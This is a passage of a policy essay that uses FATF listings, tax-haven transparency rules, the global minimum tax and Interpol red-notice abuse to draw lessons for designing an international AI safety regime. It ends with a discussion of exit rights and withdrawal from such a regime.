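3. If the evaluators find serious weaknesses, FATF's members decide whether to list the jurisdiction. A government that promises reforms by a deadline goes on the "grey list". One that doesn't do enough can go on the "black list".
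4. For black-listed jurisdictions, FATF asks all countries to make their banks check transactions more closely and, in the worst cases, to restrict them.
5. Once the government has completed its reforms, inspectors visit again and FATF takes it off the list.

FATF has no sanctions of its own and relies on banks to apply pressure, as Zerden (2022) explains in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*. Banks have reason to be careful because regulators can punish them for handling criminal money. HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012, partly for letting Mexican drug cartels launder money. Checking a client in a listed country takes staff time, so dropping a client that brings in little business may be cheaper. Small countries are especially exposed because their banks rely on larger foreign banks, called correspondent banks, to make dollar payments.

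Banks may even do more than FATF wants. In its *grey list* (2026), FATF says it does not call for extra checks on the listed jurisdictions, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers.

According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, FATF examined 47 countries and territories and listed 23 of them as non-cooperative, 15 in 2000 and 8 in 2001. The first list included the Bahamas, Liechtenstein, Israel and Russia. None of the first 15 was a FATF member, although FATF threatened to suspend Austria until it agreed to abolish anonymous savings accounts.

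Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, got off FATF's blacklist after abolishing 400 shell banks (banks with no real office or staff), as Money Laundering Bulletin's *Blacklist shrinks to two* reported. Myanmar stayed on the list longer, and in late 2003 FATF called on its members to take countermeasures against it. BFSB's *FATF Counter Measures for Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories* (2003) gives examples, including systematic reporting of transactions and more caution about letting a listed country's banks open branches. The list was empty by October 2006.

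Myanmar is back on the black list, with Iran and North Korea. FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list on 30 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June and the October notice mentions no additions, which leaves 18, including Kenya, Kuwait, Vietnam and the British Virgin Islands.

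Monaco spent a little over two years on the list. In that time it hired more financial investigators, seized more suspected criminal property and asked foreign governments to seize assets more often, but it is still a monarchy with very low taxes.

### How much listing costs a country

The best-known estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund study, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which found that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year would therefore lose about $1.9 billion in foreign capital inflows in a quarter.

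Countries that FATF lists tend to have other problems that also deter investors. To separate these from the effect of listing, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 variables built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. They used a machine-learning method to select the variables that best predicted either capital flows or listing, and controlled for those. Their main sample ran from 2000 to 2017 and covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had listed.

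The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6% to 10.5%. Using only the quarters immediately around the listing lowered the estimate to 4.8%. Listings made up just 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual countries could strongly influence the result.

A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimated a much smaller drop in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. The estimate is smaller partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, and banks often start pulling back during the evaluation that precedes it. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After FATF removed a country from the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, perhaps because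 banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Other studies disagree on whether there is any effect. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle's 2009 study of 38 tax havens, which found little systematic change in bank flows. They also cite Collin, Cook and Soramäki, who used records of international payments between 2004 and 2014 and found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but showed no consistent change in the number they sent.

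*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) reports one of the larger effects of listing, a fall of about 15% to 16% in bank inflows between 2010 and 2015. It argues that listing works through the market when investors trust whoever made the list and the listed country has to compete for their money. This would explain why listing has influenced Monaco and the Bahamas but not North Korea, which has little foreign investment to lose. It may also explain some of the weaker results, because banks consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they may learn little from a FATF listing.

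The evidence suggests that listing usually does some financial harm, though probably less than the 7.6% figure implies. Governments may fear it more than the average loss would justify, because they can't know in advance how their banks' foreign partners will react. Morris, Howell and de Koker (2024) found little sign of widespread unintended harm from recent listings, but called for more research on causation and on the effects in individual countries.

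### New laws and continued laundering

Lagarda and Verastegui point out that a fall in capital flows doesn't show that there is less money laundering. New laws don't show it either. FATF reported in 2022 that technical compliance (roughly, having the required laws and institutions) had risen from 36% to 76% in ten years, but that many countries still used them poorly. The best-known estimate of results dates from 2011, when the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put laundered money at about 2.7% of world output and thought that authorities seized around 0.2% of it.

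For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested the rules more directly in a field experiment. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies and emailed about 3,700 firms that sell them, in more than 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, and some of the worst results came from the United States.

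Outside pressure changed the havens' laws and the conduct of their firms, but the states that applied the pressure did not do as much at home. The United States passed a law in 2021 that would have made most small companies report their real owners to the government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has never put the United States on its black or grey list.

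FATF has tried to close the gap between laws and results by giving more weight to what countries achieve against laundering in the evaluations that began in late 2025, according to FATF (2025). An AI agreement that certified jurisdictions would need to give weight to results from the start. It could also borrow the method of *Global Shell Games* and have inspectors pose as customers trying to rent enough compute for a banned training run. A cloud provider would fail this test if it never asked what the chips were for, regardless of what its country's law required.

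### From the 1998 tax campaign to automatic exchange

Tax havens resisted for longer. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a report against harmful tax competition. Two years later it named 35 tax havens and threatened measures against any that didn't cooperate.

*Havens in a Storm* (Sharman, 2006) describes how the havens defeated this campaign. They pointed out that Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members, had refused to accept the same standards, and many promised to reform only if all OECD members did too. The OECD relied on its reputation for impartial expertise, so the charge of hypocrisy hurt it. In May 2001 the new American administration withdrew much of its support, and the OECD then reduced its demands, asking mainly that havens share tax information on request.

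The Bahamas, Liechtenstein, Nauru and Panama were on both the OECD's list and FATF's first list, and they conceded much more to FATF. Money laundering is harder to defend in public than low taxes. The United States also strongly supported FATF's campaign, especially after the September 2001 attacks, and banks could enforce it.

The financial crisis revived the tax campaign. In 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against havens that didn't sign treaties to exchange bank information, and havens signed more than 300 treaties that year. Most of these only required a haven to answer specific requests, so a tax office had to suspect someone before it could ask. Often it had no grounds for suspicion.

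Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used data on who held bank deposits in which havens to study the treaties' effects. When a haven signed a treaty with a country, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11%. But most of the money seems to have moved to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country, instead of returning home. The least cooperative havens gained deposits, and the total in all havens hardly changed.

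*The End of Banking Secrecy?* (Financial Transparency Coalition, 2012) describes a conversation secretly recorded after France and Switzerland changed their tax treaty in August 2009. One of the richest people in France was discussing her two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. He thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France, so he suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

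In the same article, Johannesen and Zucman recommended that havens report all foreigners' accounts automatically, without waiting for a request. The United States had already passed a law in 2010, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), that required foreign banks to report Americans' accounts or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends. A bank that earned $200 million a year in interest on American bonds would lose $60 million of it by refusing, probably far more than it could make from hiding Americans' savings. More than 100 governments signed agreements to help their banks comply.

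Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities send each other data on accounts every year. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands. The United States does not take part, and it sends its FATCA partners less information than it gets from them.

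Automatic exchange seems to have worked much better than the early treaties. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* from the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated that people once hid most of their offshore financial wealth from tax authorities, but by 2022 only about a quarter of it escaped tax. Offshore wealth had not shrunk relative to the world economy. The estimate depends on assumptions about how accurately banks report, so the true share could be quite different.

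Some evaders also moved their money again. The standard didn't cover property, and the economists Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimated that about a quarter of the money that left havens because of it went into foreign real estate. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found that deposits in havens fell by more than a tenth, while the United States appeared to attract some of the money. But there were fewer places to hide money than in 2009, and buying property is slower and more expensive than moving money to another bank.

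### The 15% minimum tax

Automatic exchange applies mainly to individuals. Companies can often cut their taxes legally by recording profits in a haven. In 2021 more than 130 jurisdictions agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they make a profit.

Governments designed the tax to work even if some havens refused to join. If a company pays less than 15% in one country, other countries can collect the difference, called a top-up tax. According to the accounting firm RSM US, the country where the company made the profit may collect first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country may, and if neither does, the other countries where the group operates can.

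Suppose a French company records €100 million of profit in a haven and has almost no staff or equipment there. In millions of euros, the result is:

| The haven's choice | Haven collects | France collects | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 5% tax | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 15% tax, or 5% with its own top-up | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The company pays €15 million in every case, so a haven can't attract it with a rate below 15%. If the haven sets a lower rate anyway, France collects money the haven could have kept. This is why havens such as Bermuda, which had long had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals. Other countries only had to threaten to collect the tax themselves if the havens didn't.

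The top-up tax is smaller when a company has real activity in the haven. The full formula is (15% − *t*)(*P* − *S*), where *t* is the tax rate the company already pays, *P* is its profit and *S* is an allowance that will eventually equal 5% of its payroll plus 5% of the value of its physical assets. If the French company owned a data centre worth €1 billion in the haven, *S* would be €50 million and the top-up would fall from €10 million to €5 million. A host could therefore still use low taxes to attract data centres, though they would do much less to attract profits that exist only on paper.

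The United States helped to negotiate the deal but never adopted these rules. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the G7 agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the proposal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the G7 granted the exemption on the grounds that American law already taxed these groups' domestic and foreign profits sufficiently.

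The wider group of 147 jurisdictions accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026. It is open to any country with an adequate tax system, but only the United States qualified on that date, according to RSM. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, corporate groups with an American parent no longer owe other countries top-up taxes on profits they make in a haven. They still owe any top-up tax that the haven itself charges (EY, 2026).

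If the company in the example were American, a haven with a 5% rate and no top-up of its own would collect €5 million, and France would get nothing. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it averages foreign taxes across countries, so high taxes in Germany can partly offset low taxes in a haven. A haven that drops its top-up may therefore attract American companies again, though it would lose revenue from other countries' companies. RegFollower reports that critics say the exemption excludes powerful multinationals from the rules and shifts momentum for tax reform from the OECD to the UN.

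### What finance can teach AI governance

American support mattered a great deal at nearly every stage. The first tax campaign stalled when the United States withdrew its support, and automatic exchange spread after American law forced banks to open their records. The minimum tax lost part of its reach when the United States objected. The United States could probably start a strict regime for AI hosts in the same way, by denying them chips or customers. But it obtained exemptions for itself from the financial rules, so it might well insist on the kind of exception for great powers described earlier.

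The early treaties show the danger of partial coverage. Suppose ten havens each hold $100 billion of hidden deposits, and nine sign treaties. If half of the hidden money in those nine goes home and half moves to the tenth, the total falls from $1,000 billion to $550 billion. Tax authorities would welcome that fall. But in the earlier example of ten AI hosts, when one careless host attracted developers from the other nine, the total risk was still about 13%, compared with 18% when there was no floor.

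Even a much better result might not be enough for catastrophic AI risk. If the EU Tax Observatory is right, untaxed offshore wealth has fallen by well over half, which is a great success for a tax policy because each hidden fortune does limited harm. If AI had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and worldwide rules cut this by three-quarters, to 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years would fall from 71% to 26%. The rules would be well worth having, but the remaining risk would still be too high.

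Governments also had time to learn from their mistakes on tax. In the nineteen years between the OECD's first report and the first automatic exchanges of information, they had time to try exchanging information on request, see that money was moving to other havens, and replace requests with automatic exchange. A dangerous AI project might need only months in a permissive jurisdiction, so an AI agreement would have to cover the likely hosts before developers started to move.

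The minimum tax has the most useful design for this purpose, because it removes the host's reward for staying out. Under a rough equivalent for AI, a company's home country, its customers' countries and its chip suppliers would each apply the same safety rules if the host didn't. The company in the opening case would then gain little by moving. The comparison fails if the company wants to do something the rules forbid, because other governments can collect a missing tax later but can't undo a training run. They would need to deny the company chips beforehand.

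Small states had little say in any of these rules. FATF's roughly 40 members set the standards and decide the lists, and most of the jurisdictions bound by them take part only through regional bodies. In *Do Things Fall Apart?*, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) question the assumption that FATF's listing process is infallible and point to its politics and biases. Later work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argues that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The African group Civic Advisory Hub, cited by Just Security, says that grey-listed governments often overreact with new regulations, some of which have harmed charities and civic groups.

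A government that resents a rule may pass the required law but do little to enforce it, which is also the main weakness of Resolution 1540. Giving likely hosts a vote on the rules, and money to enforce them, could therefore make a worldwide AI ban safer as well as fairer. It would also slow agreement, and some hosts would use their votes to ask for weaker rules. Every state has a vote in the UN's current negotiations on a tax convention, and the United States walked out of them in February 2025.

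The havens' experience is mostly encouraging for the journalist in the opening case. Monaco could satisfy FATF without sending any refugee home. Automatic exchange carries more risk for her, because her new bank might report her savings to the government she fled if she still counts as a tax resident there. The OECD's standard requires governments to keep the data confidential and use it properly, and lets a country suspend exchanges with one that doesn't. The option to suspend protects her only if officials in her new country are willing to say publicly that her old government can't be trusted.

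## How authoritarian states abuse global enforcement tools

When a foreign government asks police to arrest someone, refusing more or less accuses that government of lying, so police usually take the request on trust. A government can exploit this trust to use a tool meant for fighting crime against its critics. Broad definitions of extremism and fraud let it label almost any opponent an extremist or a fraudster, and if the request is secret, the target can't contest it. By the time anyone independent reviews the case, the target may have spent months in jail or without a bank account.

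The best-documented example is Interpol, through which police in 196 countries share information. It has helped catch war criminals and mafia leaders, which is why few people want to abolish it.

### From request to arrest

A red notice asks police worldwide to locate a person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition, as Amnesty International USA explains. It is not an international arrest warrant, and each country decides what legal force to give it. The process works roughly like this:

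1. A court or prosecutor issues a warrant at home, and the country's Interpol office asks the organisation's headquarters in Lyon for a red notice.
2. A task force in Lyon checks whether the request follows Interpol's rules.
3. If it does, Interpol circulates the notice to all its members, usually without publishing it. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* reports that fewer than 10% of the 86,000 red notices in circulation are public.
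4. A border officer in another country finds the name in the database. Some countries arrest the person at once, while others first require a warrant of their own.
5. The requesting country asks for extradition, and a court or minister decides.
6. The person can ask a review body, the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF), to delete the notice.

Step 2 is the only check before an arrest that doesn't depend on the country where the person is. The task force has 45 staff, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on Paper*, written by two barristers who represent people named in notices. Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of INTERPOL Red Notices issued* reports that Interpol issued a record 15,548 red notices in 2024. That is about 345 per staff member, or one and a half per working day, not counting requests they rejected.

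A diffusion is a lighter version of a red notice that a state sends only to the countries it chooses. For years, Interpol routinely checked only red notices before they went out, according to the human rights group Freedom for Eurasia. Police could therefore act on a diffusion before Interpol had reviewed it.

### The ban on political use

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids it from undertaking "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Many cases have both political and ordinary criminal elements, so reviewers ask whether the political ones predominate. A government that wants a critic arrested is therefore more likely to succeed with a charge of embezzlement than with a charge of insulting the president.

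In 2024 the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 red notices and diffusions, up from 1,598 the year before. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* shows that only about 8% broke Article 3, and another 5% broke Article 2, which requires respect for human rights. The rest were refused or cancelled for other reasons, so not all of them should be counted as persecution.

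The commission received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, the most ever, and closed 2,717, according to *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (McHenry and Kamara, 2025). In 2017 it had received 975, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026). About 45% of the 2024 requests asked for data to be corrected or deleted, and most of the rest asked what data Interpol held. When the commission ruled on deletion, it found that the data broke Interpol's rules in about 60% of cases.

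This 60% is not the error rate for all notices, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. It also includes cases where the requesting country never answered the commission's questions. Among the harder cases, which the commission decides in full session, 65% of the data complied. But the figures leave out people who can't afford a lawyer or don't know about a notice.

Bromund points out in *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* that the share of data found compliant rose from 26% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. McHenry attributed part of the rise to governments answering more often, which doesn't mean they abuse the system less. The commission also can't decide whether an accusation is true, so if police forge their evidence carefully, it can rule only on whether the file follows the rules.

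Interpol has made real reforms. It set up the task force in 2016, and a new statute for the commission took effect in March 2017, with a nine-month deadline for deletion requests. It also adopted a policy against keeping notices on recognised refugees when the country they fled had requested those notices. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) describes further changes to the statute and the data rules in November 2025.

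Delay remains the main weakness. About 30% of deletion requests took longer than nine months in 2024, and McHenry expected the figures to worsen in 2025 before new staff and software improved them. European defence lawyers complain in ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) that a state can prolong the delay, and so keep a notice alive, by stalling its replies.

### Al-Araibi, Hasan and Pestrikov

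Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, fled to Australia after Bahraini police jailed him and, he says, tortured him. A Bahraini court then sentenced him in his absence to ten years for vandalising a police station, although he had been playing in a televised match around the time of the attack. Australia recognised him as a refugee. In November 2018 he flew to Thailand on his honeymoon, and Thai police arrested him at Bangkok airport on an Interpol red notice that Bahrain had requested. Australia's Interpol office had told the Thais he was coming, apparently without knowing that he was a refugee.

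Interpol cancelled the notice within days because it broke the refugee policy, but Thailand held him for 76 days. By then Bahrain had asked for his extradition directly, which Interpol had no power to block. He went home only after footballers and governments campaigned for him and Bahrain dropped its request.

Idris Hasan is a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim people in western China, who left the country in 2012. In July 2021 he was travelling from Turkey to Amsterdam, where he hoped to get asylum, when Moroccan police detained him in Casablanca on an Interpol red notice requested by China. Interpol withdrew the notice the following month. According to Tatlow's *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (2026), he still spent 43 months in jail and now lives in Canada with his family.

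Even a quick correction by Interpol may come too late, because the arrest gives the persecuting state time to start extradition proceedings. The outcome depends on the country holding the prisoner. In March 2025, Kenyan officials recognised within a day that Sudan's notice against the opposition politician Yassir Arman was political, and released him.

An Interpol alert can harm its target without putting him in jail. Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium company that the state wanted to nationalise. In June 2022 the Russian authorities accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds. He fled to France for fear of arrest, and Russia sent out an Interpol diffusion. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reports that he couldn't rent a flat and that banks froze his accounts. The commission deleted the diffusion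 in April 2024, seven months after he complained, and found that the case had a mostly political dimension.

### What the leaked files show

Pestrikov's story comes from thousands of internal Interpol documents that a whistleblower gave to the BBC and the French outlet Disclose, which published their findings in January 2026. According to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*, Russia had more wanted notices in circulation than any other country in September 2024, with 4,817 red notices and 5,240 diffusions.

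Interpol put Russia under special checks in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but still approved about 90% of Russian requests. The commission removed roughly half of those that people challenged. Red Notice Monitor calls this gap the clearest available measure of false positives. The gap is a bad sign, but the true share of abusive notices could be well below half, because Russia also seeks people for ordinary crimes such as murder, and their lawyers may see little point in complaining.

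The task force did block fourteen requests from Russia between January and April 2024. Seven of them were against judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. Reviewers are less likely to recognise a provincial businessman than targets this famous.

When Interpol watches one channel more closely, governments can use another. Belarus was under special checks, but in August 2024 police at the Albania-Greece border stopped the opposition figure Veronika Tsepkalo because Belarus had reported her car as stolen. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its files. Russia used Interpol's messaging system to ask German and Armenian police for information about the exiled journalist Armen Aramyan, without mentioning that he was a journalist. It also asked Turkish police about two of Putin's leading opponents and got detailed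 answers.

Interpol has reportedly relaxed its checks on Russia since then. It won't say which countries it restricts, arguing that secrecy keeps them cooperating against real criminals. Secrecy may have that effect, but it also prevents a border officer in Casablanca or Bangkok from knowing which requests to doubt.

Democracies occasionally misuse the system too. The anti-whaling activist Paul Watson waited thirteen years for Interpol to delete a red notice that Japan had requested.

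Nobody knows how common abuse of these tools is. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, a report for the American organisation Freedom House, counted 126 incidents in 2025 in which governments physically attacked, detained or otherwise directly repressed critics abroad. Eleven involved Interpol notices or diffusions. The count leaves out people who never learn why a bank or consulate turned them down.

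Interpol's powers are still growing. At its assembly in Hong Kong, which ended on 3 December 2026, members voted unanimously to make permanent the Silver Notice, which asks police to trace a suspect's assets (INTERPOL, 2026). The barrister Ben Keith told Tatlow that tracing money worldwide would help against crime, but that a Silver Notice is easier to get than a Red Notice and harder to remove. A dissident could go bankrupt before the commission reached her case. The assembly was also due to fill all seven seats on the commission. Member states, including those the commission rules against, nominate and elect the candidates.

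### Terrorist finance and civil society

Governments can also restrict critics' money at home and cite international rules as the reason. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliges every state to criminalize financing terrorism and to freeze the assets of people who commit or support it. The resolution doesn't define terrorism, so each government could use its own definition. It also calls on states not to accept claims of political motivation as grounds for refusing to extradite alleged terrorists. This helps against real bombers, but it also hinders someone like Hasan, who needs to prove political motivation.

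The following month FATF, which runs the grey and black lists described earlier, added a standard on charities and other non-profits. It called them "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse and asked countries to review their laws. The standard became Recommendation 8.

Many governments have tightened control over civil society in the name of combating the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. In December 2020, Turkey passed Law 7262, officially about financing such weapons, but only a handful of its 43 articles deal with them. Others let the interior minister suspend associations' staff and board members who have been charged with, but not convicted of, financing terrorism or certain other crimes. The law also expanded audits and raised fines for unauthorised online fundraising. That year, Serbia's anti-money-laundering office used its powers over terrorist finance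 to ask banks for the records of 57 people and organisations, including journalists and human rights groups.

FATF changed its standard on non-profits twice. In 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits in general were particularly vulnerable, and told governments to concentrate on those at risk. In 2023 it required measures to be focused, proportionate and based on risk, and not to unduly disrupt legitimate work, so a country with excessive controls now also falls short of the standard.

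### Did the standard cause the restrictions?

The early standard probably caused some of the harm. In his 2012 study *Counter-terrorism, "Policy Laundering" and the FATF*, Ben Hayes found that only five countries had earned the top mark for their rules on non-profits. Two of them, Egypt and Tunisia, were dictatorships when the evaluators visited. A government that read those evaluations could reasonably conclude that FATF approved of strict control.

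Turkey's law is harder to interpret. FATF's evaluators had criticised the country in 2019 over proliferation finance, among other things, and Turkey risked grey-listing, which helps to explain the timing. But the evaluators wanted measures aimed at the non-profits at risk, whereas parliament tightened control over associations in general. FATF grey-listed Turkey anyway in October 2021 and told it not to disrupt legitimate non-profits. If Turkey had only been trying to comply, it would presumably have narrowed the law then. Turkey left the grey list in 2024 with the law still in force.

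Nicaragua looks more like a case of pure pretext. Its government cited FATF's standards while closing well over a thousand organisations in 2022. FATF publicly expressed concern about this misuse, but the closures continued. FATF nevertheless took Nicaragua off the grey list that October, so the government faced no visible penalty.

Governments also restrict civil society without FATF's help. In *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had restricted foreign funding of local groups between 1993 and 2012, typically when aid was rising after competitive elections. These rulers seem to have feared losing power more than FATF. Most likely, the FATF standard rarely made governments want to restrict critics, but it affected when they acted and gave them a respectable reason. Nobody appears to have measured how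 many of the laws would have passed without it.

### How European courts refused a UN asset freeze

The Security Council also kept its own list of people linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and every state had to freeze the assets of everyone on it. A government proposed a name, and a committee of the Council's fifteen members approved it unless one of them objected. The person got no hearing and, in the early years, was usually given no reasons. Any member could also block a person's removal from the list.

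The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets two days later. His accuser was the United States rather than a dictatorship, but the procedure would have worked the same way for either. He sued in the EU's courts:

1. In 2005 the lower court rejected his case. It held that UN obligations came first and that it could check the freeze only against the few most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture.
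2. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overruled it. The Court said that it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Council's resolution, and that no treaty could override the EU's basic rights. Since nobody had told Kadi the evidence against him, he could neither defend himself nor get a proper review. The Court struck down the regulation as it applied to him, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.
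3. The European Commission sent him a short summary of reasons, considered his comments and froze his assets again. In 2010 the lower court struck this down too.
4. In July 2013 the Court of Justice agreed. At least one of the reasons had to rest on a solid factual basis, and it found that some were too vague and that the authorities had produced no evidence for the others.

The UN committee had already removed him in October 2012, after eleven years.

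After the judgments, EU members risked having to choose between obeying the Security Council and obeying their own courts. In December 2009, fifteen months after the first ruling for Kadi, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson gathers information, hears the person and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after sixty days unless the whole committee votes to keep the name or a member takes the matter to the Council. A single member can therefore no longer keep someone listed just by objecting. Most of the requests decided so far have ended in removal. But the Ombudsperson covers only the al-Qaeda list, and people on other UN sanctions lists still have weaker procedures.

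Strictly speaking, the EU had disobeyed the UN. Independent European judges could refuse to uphold the sanctions against Kadi, which a single world court answering to the UN Security Council might never have done. Their refusal also improved the sanctions procedure for people in other countries. The case is a good example of pluralism limiting a global tool without abolishing it.

Interpol is harder to challenge in this way because its legal immunity generally keeps national courts away from its files. The commission is meant to provide the remedy instead. In June, *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) warned that the proposed agreement would make it easier for autocracies to persecute people who have taken refuge abroad.

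### What an AI safety regime would offer an abuser

No global AI regime exists, so nobody has abused one yet. The table's middle column lists documented uses of similar powers, some by democracies, and the last column is speculation.

| Power | Documented use of a similar power | What an abuser might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on its government | Search a newspaper's servers for its sources |
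| Watch lists of researchers | China's red notice against Hasan | Report an exiled engineer as planning a banned training run |
| Denial of chips or AI services | The June 2026 American order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models | Call a rival's or an opposition group's computing unsafe |
| Monitoring of rented compute | Serbia's request for critics' bank records | Find out who hosts an encrypted messaging service |

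Powers that target individuals are easier to abuse against dissidents than limits on the size of chip clusters, which few dissidents own. A list of people who may have dangerous knowledge targets individuals, as a red notice does. The draft agreement on superintelligence described earlier would have governments interview researchers and track where they work. A government that wanted an engineer back could accuse her of banned research as easily as Russia accused Pestrikov of a financial crime. The journalist in the opening case is less exposed because she lacks those skills, but her government might say that she rents computing power for someone who has them.

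Two features of AI would make false accusations harder to expose than they are now. First, a description of a banned method could help someone use it, so a government would have a plausible reason to withhold the evidence from the accused, the same treatment Kadi complained of. Second, a real emergency may leave only hours to act, so the enforcement regime would have to restrict people first and review their cases afterwards.

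Late review protects people poorly. Suppose an AI watch list approved 90% of a government's abusive requests, and a review body removed every one of them nine months later. Each request would restrict its target for about eight months on average, and the government would lose almost nothing by making it. Halving the review time would cut the average to about four months. Catching 80% of abusive requests before they took effect would cut it to less than two, but would also delay valid requests.

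Court challenges like Kadi's could also be dangerous when the disputed order is meant to stop a training run. Frozen money does little damage while judges deliberate, but courts in a permissive host country might suspend the order and let the run continue. The European Court gave the EU three months to correct its mistake in Kadi's case, and in that time a developer could finish the run and copy the model abroad.

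## Terms on which exit rights and a global safety regime can coexist

A watch list that stops an exiled engineer at a border and an order that stops a training run restrict different kinds of exit. A floor, the small set of worldwide prohibitions described earlier, affects each kind differently.

| Who leaves | Example | Can a floor allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The journalist flees to the second state | Yes |
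| A company | A developer moves its training runs abroad | Yes, if the prohibitions follow it |
| A territory | Ukraine leaves the Soviet Union | Yes, if the new state takes over the prohibitions |
| A member state | North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty | This is the hard case |

Countries can let people leave more easily when more of them share the same minimum safety rules. A journalist who moves abroad endangers nobody there, so the rules give no reason to stop her. An engineer who knows how to carry out a banned training run is a harder case. If only some states ban such runs, they have a reason to keep her from moving to the others. Her departure matters much less if every country likely to host her has the ban, because she can't do that work there either.

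Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed and its weapons scientists lost their pay. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that eventually supported tens of thousands of these scientists by funding civilian research. The programme didn't need a worldwide list of physicists, though some scientists may still have sold what they knew.

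A company may have good reasons to move to another country, such as lower taxes there or a hostile government at home. Minimum global safety rules can allow this if chip suppliers, customers' governments and the new host country all apply the same prohibitions. The move itself is the riskiest moment, because model weights can cross a border in half an hour. Inspectors in the new country would need access before inspectors in the old one gave theirs up.

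International law is unclear on whether a territory that separates from a state remains bound by that state's treaties. A 1978 convention says that it generally does, but the convention lets former colonies start afresh, and only a couple of dozen states have joined it. An AI agreement could settle the question in advance by extending its prohibitions to any new state on a member's former territory. In return, members could promise not to cite AI risk as a reason to oppose independence, which they would otherwise be tempted to do. When President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" in August 1991, his government was worried about who would control the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

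### Leaving the regime itself

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea used this clause after building up nuclear material and expertise while it was a member.

The same clause would be riskier in an AI agreement. Suppose ten states could host frontier AI, and each independently has a 2% chance of withdrawing in any year. The chance that at least one leaves within ten years is 87%. Three months might be enough to train a dangerous system.

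The draft agreement on superintelligence requires a departing state to give up its larger chip clusters and threatens it with force if it later breaks the ban. Critics can reply that a regime no one can leave is a form of permanent rule, and they are right that states could not escape it.

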